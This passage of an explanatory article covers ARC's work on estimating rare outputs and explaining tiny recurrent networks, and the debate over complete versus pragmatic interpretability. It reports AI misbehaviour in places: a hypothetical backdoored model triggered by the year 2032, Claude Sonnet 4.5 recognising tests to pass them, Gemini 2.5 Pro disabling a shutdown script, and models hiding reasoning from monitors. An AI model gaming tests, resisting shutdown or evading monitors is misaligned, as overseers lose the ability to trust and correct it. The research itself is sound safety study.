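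This roughly matches or beats sampling on half-spaces and #3-SAT, apart from logarithmic factors. It does less well on the permanent of a random grid of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to choose one 1 from each row without using any column twice. If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, it is easy to match sampling because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated.

All these solutions depend on the problem being random and highly symmetrical. ARC has no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from an uneven distribution or from a learning algorithm. It also expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights over and over, to be much harder than random MLPs. Reusing weights makes interesting structure more likely to arise by chance.

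### Estimating rare outputs

For safety, the most important results of the MLP experiments are about rare events. Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model's output will have a property that is too rare to measure by sampling.

To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their networks with a function that returns 1 if the incoming sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. Their algorithm, with K = 3, used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities below about one in 5,700, sampling was worse than answering 0. The algorithm's error was still under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

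Third-order cumulants are especially useful here. Suppose a sum has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1. To a first approximation, the third cumulant doesn't change the average of the sum's ReLU, but it raises the probability that the sum exceeds 3 from 0.00135 to about 0.0019, a 44% increase. Accordingly, fitting a Gaussian to the sampled mean and variance did much worse than cumulant propagation. Adding a sampled third cumulant helped, but cumulant propagation calculated that cumulant more accurately.

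Trained language models are a much harder case. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the experiments with small transformers in which importance sampling beat ARC's best method based on the model's internals. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each model and kind of text, they picked 256 unlikely tokens (words or parts of words) as targets.

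Suppose a model outputs "tree" only if the prompt starts with a word that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there. With importance sampling, one can start half the prompts with that word and count each "tree" as two millionths, which gives the right average. To decide which tokens to use more often, Wu and Hilton used gradients to find those that would raise the target's score. Their simpler method changed the probability of each input token separately. It worked better on the smallest models, while a second method that allowed for interactions between tokens worked better on larger ones.

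Quadratic logit decomposition, ARC's method based on internals, recombines parts of the model's final activations. Every method is limited to 65,536 runs, which give this one about 4.3 billion combinations. After sorting the parts, it can count the successful combinations without checking each one. The method makes the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is standard normal, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

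Importance sampling has a different weakness, because it has to find inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the function as random immediately gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

Hilton applies this to deceptive alignment. A model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news from 2032, but the model might notice that they had named an implausible president. They could instead fill in such details at random, so that at least a few of the documents are convincing. An estimator that examined the model might find three units that check different details and together cause misbehaviour, without needing a document that activates all three. Developers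 could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them.

The comparison between methods also depends on how one scores them. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's main score is

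p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Estimating a tenth of the true probability gives a loss of 6.7, whereas estimating ten times the true probability gives a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of 0 gives an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. They propose a family of scores that stay finite when the estimate is 0 and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

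On the same transformers, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities. They also tested a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies at random.

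When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were usually overestimates. The new method still relies on random sampling, drawing activations from a fitted distribution that treats their whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to places where that distribution didn't match the model's real activations.

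## Explaining small trained networks completely

The results for random networks depend on the weights being random. Wu and colleagues' algorithm tracks the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian and drops the rest, which is justified only if the rest are small. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects training to make particular high-order dependencies between units much more important, so an estimator for trained networks would need a way to identify which ones to track.

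Means and covariances can be insufficient even for three activations. Let a and b be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let c = ab. All the covariances are 0, yet any two of the activations determine the third. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2). The sum a + b + c is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so the unit's average is 0.25. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat the sum as Gaussian and estimate the average as about 0.11. To do better, it needs the third-order cumulant κ(a, b, c), which is 1.

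A layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million third-order cumulants, one for each set of three units, but only 65,536 weights connect it to another layer of the same width. An explanation about as long as the network therefore cannot list every cumulant. It could list only the few that matter, which the Alignment Research Center gives as an example of advice.

### A collection of tiny networks

To study what training puts into a network, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used networks small enough to analyse by hand. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training sets. The networks belong to four families, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 2, 9, 4, that is the third position.

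These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The hidden units start at 0. After reading the number xₜ, their activations change from hₜ to

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

Here W_hi holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, and W_hh holds the weights from the hidden units to themselves. After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights, W_oh, turns the activations into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has no biases, so with d hidden units and lists of n numbers it has d² + d + nd parameters.

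ARC wants to explain why these networks are accurate on lists of independent standard normal numbers. It counts a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy as an explanation, though some estimates are very poor. For example, one could guess an accuracy of 10% for lists of ten numbers without looking at the weights.

ARC's practical test is whether the estimates are as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Its stricter test, "full understanding", uses surprise accounting and requires the total surprise to be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would match what training found, the total surprise can be at most about 40 bits. ARC would regard passing even the practical test on most of the larger networks as a major breakthrough.

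| Hidden units | List length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

### Ten parameters, step by step

With a list of two numbers, x and then y, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's analysis of the trained network led it to a set of weights that solves this task perfectly, and these are easier to follow than the trained ones. The input weights are 1 and −1, so after the first number the two units hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), just as in the absolute-value network. Each unit then feeds into itself with weight −1 and into the other with weight 1. After the second number, they hold

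ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y)

The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, or y − x. The score for the second position is x − y. For the list 3, 5, the units hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has less tidy weights. Rescaling its units can make the input weights exactly 1 and −1 without changing the output, because multiplying everything that enters a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number has no overall effect. After rescaling, the first unit feeds into itself with weight −p and into the second with weight r. The second feeds into itself with weight −s and into the first with weight q. Here p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1.

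Suppose x is positive. After the second number, the units hold ReLU(y − px) and ReLU(rx − y). Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The output weights make D equal to v times the second unit minus u times the first, where u and v are positive. There are three cases:

- If y is below px, only the second unit is active, and D = v(rx − y). This is positive, so the network picks the second position. That is right, because y is smaller than x.
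- If y is above rx, only the first unit is active, and D = −u(y − px). This is negative, so the network picks the first position, which is also right.
- If y is between px and rx, both units are active, and D = (up + vr)x − (u + v)y. The network is right throughout this range only if up + vr equals u + v.

For negative x, there are three similar cases, and the last of them requires uq + vs to equal u + v.

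The network can therefore be wrong only when both units are active. In the trained network, the two sides of each equation agree to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). When x is 2, the network might change its answer at y = 2.001 instead of y = 2. Pairs of standard normal numbers, plotted as points, are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of directions in which the network is wrong. These directions form two wedges with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 radians. Dividing this angle by the full circle, 2π, gives about one error in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

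ARC then adds up the surprise. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, adds 14 bits. Checking whether x or y has the larger coefficient in the four cases with one active unit adds 4 more. The two near-equalities add 11 bits each, because a random pair of numbers would agree that closely only about once in 2,048 tries. The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. The total could arguably be 36, since the sizes of the recurrent weights already determine the four coefficient comparisons.

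ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make the two sides nearly equal in both cases. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming to understand the network fully. But nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation training supplied, so the claim rests partly on judgement.

### Symmetries in the 32-parameter network

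The analysis of the ten-parameter network was close to brute force, since it covered every combination of active units that could occur. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a longer calculation, checking each one would soon take more bits than the weights contain and more time than sampling.

For the network with four hidden units and lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The perfect two-unit network has an exact symmetry: changing the signs of both inputs swaps the two units, so checking the positive values of x also covers the negative ones. Training produces symmetries that hold only approximately, and relying on more of them saves computation but can make the estimate less accurate. ARC produced two estimates for the four-unit network, which rely on different symmetries and therefore use different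 amounts of computation.

Because a single estimate could be close to the truth by luck, ARC averaged the squared error of its method over many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to the weights to change the network's accuracy noticeably. By this test, the method roughly matched sampling. Retraining the network from different random seeds would be a better test but would take more compute. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to set the weights of an improved version by hand, raising accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%.

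### What five of sixteen units do

In the 432-parameter network, there are too many combinations of active units to go through, even with symmetries. ARC looked instead for units whose weights form a recognisable pattern, and found one in units 2 and 4. After rescaling, they receive almost nothing from the other units, and their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1. If A and B are their activations, then reading a new number x changes them to approximately

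A′ = ReLU(A + B) and B′ = ReLU(x − A − B)

For the list 2, 1, 5, the pair (A, B) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2), then (2, 0), then (2, 3). A + B is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. A is the maximum before the latest number, and B is the amount by which that number raised it.

Units 6 and 7 build on this pair. Unit 7 computes ReLU(A + B − x), which is how far the new number falls short of the maximum. Unit 6 computes ReLU(A − x). Because this leaves out B, it equals x subtracted from the maximum of every number except the one just before x. Unit 1 combines these four units to leave out the number one step further back.

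Such leave-one-out maximums are useful for this task because together they show where the largest number is and how large the second-largest is. In the list 2, 9, 4, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 4, while leaving out either of the others has no effect. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden units, so the trained network, which has only 16, can't be using the same construction.

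Most of the other 11 units connect strongly to many others and show no such simple pattern. ARC also rounded weights to 0, 1 or −1 without tracking the resulting errors, which matter more in units that build on several others. ARC therefore has a convincing account of some parts but no estimate of how often the whole network is right. The earlier work on modular addition has a similar gap wherever it describes an algorithm without bounding the error.

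ARC has asked other researchers for a method of estimating this network's accuracy from its weights that works as well as sampling. For example, running the network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC also released five more networks of the same design, and a good method should work on those too.

### What other people have found

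Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo* and published their code. The first studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8, and looked at the part of each sum that comes from the previous step's activations. This is well approximated by

a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest appeared. Each unit has its own coefficients a and b. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance in these quantities, though nearer 95% for some subsets.

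The formula is consistent with ARC's account of unit 6. If the number left out is the largest, the remaining maximum is S, so a should be 0 and b should be 1. Otherwise the maximum is still M, so a should be 1 and b should be 0. The formula also covers unit 8, which ARC's account does not. But the reader had fitted it to observed activations and could only partly explain how the weights produce it. Under ARC's rule, a good fit on the inputs tried doesn't justify assuming that the formula fits the rest.

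The second reader, Martin Keane, tried to describe the whole network. Removing almost any unit badly reduced its accuracy, so it seems to use all of them. Setting every number in a list except the largest two to zero raised the accuracy to 100%. On these simplified lists, the activations follow a spiral as the network reads further, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates which of the two numbers comes first.

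A reply asked Keane to turn this description into an estimate of accuracy, deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step. Once these are known, the ReLU functions act linearly, and all the steps after the largest two numbers can be combined into a single matrix for each pair of positions. The effect on the scores was simple. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when the second-largest comes first.

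This helps explain how the network represents positions, but it doesn't yet explain the 95.3%. The network makes no mistakes on the simplified lists, so its errors on ordinary lists must involve the other eight numbers, which the simplification removes. Nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets ARC's challenge.

Later research on small recurrent networks has used other tasks. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (November 2026) studies binary addition, in which the network has to remember whether to carry a 1. Earlier proofs that recurrent networks can run exact algorithms mostly relied on idealised assumptions, such as step functions or infinitely precise weights. The paper looks for exact solutions without those assumptions, but doesn't address the networks in AlgZoo.

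### Updating the advice during training

ARC regards its analysis of these networks as a warm-up, because nobody could repeat it by hand for a large model. ARC wants an algorithm to find the structure instead. The algorithm would take as input the advice for the current weights and one gradient step, and return advice for the new weights.

In the example with c = ab, the advice would start empty. If training gradually made the three activations depend on one another, the algorithm would add κ(a, b, c) to the list of cumulants to track, ideally before the dependence was strong enough to make the estimate inaccurate. ARC only suspects that something like this can work.

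The advice could, for example, describe a new, more structured distribution of weights. The estimator would then treat the trained weights as a random draw from that distribution. Suppose training has added a pattern to a random 256 × 256 weight matrix, and the amount added to each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Describing the pattern takes 512 numbers instead of 65,536. An estimator could calculate the pattern's effect and treat the rest of each weight as random, much as it does before training.

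In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) account of its research, Winer connects this to a concept called sophistication. A random string of a million bits has no short description that would let anyone reproduce it, but its randomness is the only important thing about it. Sophistication measures only the string's structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. If the advice specified such a set for a network's weights, a network with unusual weights could be treated as a typical example of a different kind of network, and ARC already has methods for some typical networks.

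The weights of units 2 and 4 in the 432-parameter network are a small example of compressible structure, because values near 0, 1 and −1 take few bits to write down. The 11 units without a clear pattern are a harder test of whether the weights can be compressed.

ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated, because of networks that begin by scrambling their own weights. It is also unclear whether an algorithm could find a good compression as fast as training creates the structure.

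### Training only the second layer

ARC has made more concrete progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights stay random and training changes only the second-layer weights. The sum entering the output unit is

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁ · x) + v₂φ(w₂ · x) + …

where φ is the activation function, the w's are the random weights into each hidden unit, and the v's are the trained weights. The output unit then applies its own activation function to f(x). The estimator has to match sampling for every choice of v, including the most difficult, on average over the random first layer. A separate algorithm has to produce the advice from a complete record of training, in time proportional to the length of that record.

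Cumulant propagation isn't suitable here because the low-order cumulants may not be the largest. With enough hidden units, training could make f very close to x² − 1, where x is one of the inputs. On standard normal inputs, this function has a mean of 0, and its next four cumulants are 2, 8, 48 and 384. If the output unit applies a ReLU to f, its average output is about 0.484, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give 0.564. Because the cumulants keep growing, an approximation that drops the higher ones can't be relied on to correct this difference.

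ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and stores its coefficients in tables, one for each degree. The table for degree 2 is a grid S with a row and a column for each input. If f has only degree-2 terms, then

f(x) = sum over i and j of Sᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, minus the sum of the Sᵢᵢ

Its variance is twice the sum of SᵢⱼSⱼᵢ over all i and j. Its third cumulant is eight times the sum of SᵢⱼSⱼₖSₖᵢ over all i, j and k. For x² − 1, S is the single number 1, and these formulas give 2 and 8. Tables of higher degree have more dimensions and can be multiplied together in many more ways. Each cumulant of f is an infinite sum over these ways.

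The estimator receives the tables as advice. With 10 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, v contains 100,000 numbers, while the table for degree 4 has 10,000 entries. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says there is room for all the necessary tables as long as the hidden layer has more units than the number of samples the estimator has to match. ARC also believes it can learn the tables alongside training. This is plausible because the tables depend linearly on v, so each change to v has a predictable effect on them.

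Adding up the infinite sum quickly enough is still an unsolved problem. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. Otherwise, the algorithm has to identify terms too small to matter and drop them before finishing the calculation. One way to identify them is to check the maximum amount by which each table, or partly calculated product, can magnify its inputs. If that maximum is small enough, the whole term is negligible.

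The finished method is likely to be complicated, so ARC doesn't know whether it would beat sampling in practice. ARC would also have to extend it to deeper networks, narrower hidden layers, and training that changes both layers. In June 2026, Winer wrote that good examples of turning structure into advice in simple models would be "a huge win" and continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

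## Complete or partial understanding as the goal of research

The largest AlgZoo network that ARC claims to understand more or less fully has 32 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. Researchers disagree about how to respond to that gap. Some still aim for complete understanding, which means accounting for all the structure a network acquired in training. Others aim for partial understanding, in which they learn enough about a network to solve a chosen problem, such as finding out why a model tried to cover up an error.

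How much of a network a researcher needs to understand depends on the problem. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 5), the third unit adds only about 0.00005 to the average output on standard normal inputs. A researcher can ignore that unit when estimating the average, but not when checking whether the network ever produces an extreme output.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

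Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who was first author on the modular addition work, once hoped for complete explanations of large models. By 2025 he thought this vision was "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. That December, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer networks.

The team had been disappointed by progress, including its own, and lists several obstacles. Networks seem to store more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units, which researchers call superposition. Networks also compensate when researchers switch off a part, so the results of interventions can be misleading. Much of the behaviour that now matters comes from AI agents, which reason at length, use tools and take many turns. The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure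 with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rest.

Models have started doing things that safety researchers had only speculated about. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

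Google DeepMind regards this as a model for the field because the researchers repaired a broken test without knowing how Sonnet recognised it. However, the direction they subtracted might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened but says researchers have to check for it.

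The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the network. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied, so the team ended the investigation.

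The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years. It accepts that complete reverse engineering is one reasonable bet among several, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by working on measurable problems.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the team's disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, the field's main tool for undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list of numbers f, called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

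f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the biases b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the latents)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second keeps most latents at zero, with a strength set by λ. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one understandable concept.

Suppose a network stores three features in two activations that can be negative. Each feature's direction is 120 degrees from the other two. The first activation changes with all three features, so it looks meaningless on its own. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction can separate the features. If only the first feature is present, the first latent is 1 and the others are 0. But if the first two features are present together, their latents are each 0.5 instead of 1. The method therefore works best when few features are present at once.

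In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safety training) that didn't appear in the training data. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to put it in capital letters.

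An ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation, was almost perfect even on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected a probe that used only a few latents to generalise better, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A probe with one latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

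Smith and colleagues also gave linear probes the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals. These probes did worse too, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The latents did help reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited as well.

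This is only one task, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But other groups had similar failures when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of the features but accounted for about 71% of the variance, which shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

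Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept using them to find things nobody had thought to test for. The autoencoders had revealed, for instance, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), argue that the difference between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains most of the conflicting results. Labelled examples and a simple probe may work better for detecting a known concept, but sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unknown ones.

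### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had also worked mainly towards fully understanding networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

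One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, such as attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances led it to act, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

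Anthropic is continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It describes models at several levels of abstraction, so it doesn't require breaking the whole network into parts first.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been worse off if they had considered only plans likely to pay off in ten years. The commenter also worried that a new generation of safety researchers would give up on fundamental understanding before learning what it would involve. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

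Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it thinks researchers already do too much undirected research because they enjoy it. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction or task that can confirm any insight.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a different objection. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that use only its inputs and outputs, and they have to compete with them. If researchers keep whichever method does best on a task, they may discard work that taught them more about the model. This is a real drawback of using task scores to allocate effort. However, a proxy task can test understanding. Google DeepMind explicitly allows a task as simple as predicting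 the effect of an intervention.

### Training networks to be easier to explain

Researchers who still want complete explanations could also change the networks. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each unit connects to few others. It then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss.

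The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. Removing the circuit from the model and leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks. This is good evidence that a small, identifiable part of each sparse model performed each task.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. This comes closer to accounting for a whole network than finding a circuit for one task does, although a weight is easier to explain when almost all the others are zero.

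However, forcing most weights to zero reduces a model's ability to predict text. The 16-fold figure compares models with a similar loss, so it leaves out the resources needed to get a sparse model to that level. A few weeks after OpenAI's paper, Google DeepMind wrote that it saw no signs of such techniques becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

OpenAI's researchers also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations, so that a mixture of layers from both could still predict text. An explanation of the sparse model might then apply to the dense one, but only as far as the bridges translate accurately.

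### Whether single neurons make sense

If ordinary networks were already easy to read, nobody would need sparse weights or autoencoders. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues for something close to this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented a neuron (a unit of the network) that responded to both cats and cars as a major obstacle. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread that evidence.

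They had studied InceptionV1, in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained new versions with improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated concepts together.

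Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that had introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination, but he found that none of them do.

For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Many neurons in current language models can activate strongly in either a positive or a negative direction, and he counts each direction as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable.

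Part of the change comes from what Cammarata counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata regards this as one concept growing branches, though a stricter judge might count two or three concepts. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where such thresholds are set, including how many of a neuron's weak activations to consider.

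Two other papers support studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that most neurons fire in one kind of context for one kind of reason, and that automatically written descriptions can predict when they fire.

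*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written on a fellowship at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it look incoherent, but its effect is the same each time. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

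Facts were harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

### From labelled neurons to behaviour

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

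Researchers have no agreed way to calculate Hilton's percentage, but it needn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. ARC can describe five of the 16 hidden units in AlgZoo's 432-parameter network but still can't derive the network's accuracy. Labelling the neurons in a language model leaves the same work to do on a much larger scale, because the labels don't yet explain how the neurons together produce a complex behaviour, such as writing a program or deciding to deceive someone.

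The number of neurons involved is also growing. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that were active for each token, and the loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

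testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that safety researchers mainly worry about unexpected behaviour in new situations, so it matters which prompts they use to study neurons. A description that is accurate on familiar text may miss a neuron's role in the rare case that matters.

The neuron results have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

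### ARC's case for slightly complex models

ARC thinks the field has neglected the problem of completely understanding slightly complex models. Most researchers either explain parts of large models or study toy networks that are simple enough to explain in full. AlgZoo is meant to fill the gap between the two. If researchers can't fully explain even networks this small, some important method is probably missing, and studying a trillion-parameter model may not reveal it.

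In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that the safety community undervalues this kind of work. He thinks many people should work on today's problems, but he wants a backup in case current alignment methods stop working on much more capable systems, because it would be difficult to develop one then, under pressure. He puts ambitious interpretability in the same category as ARC's research, provided that its explanations would be good enough for developers to use in the training loss to make a model better behaved. A partial explanation is risky for that purpose, because training could remove the visible signs of bad behaviour while the behaviour continued through parts of the model that nobody had explained.

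### Three ways to measure progress

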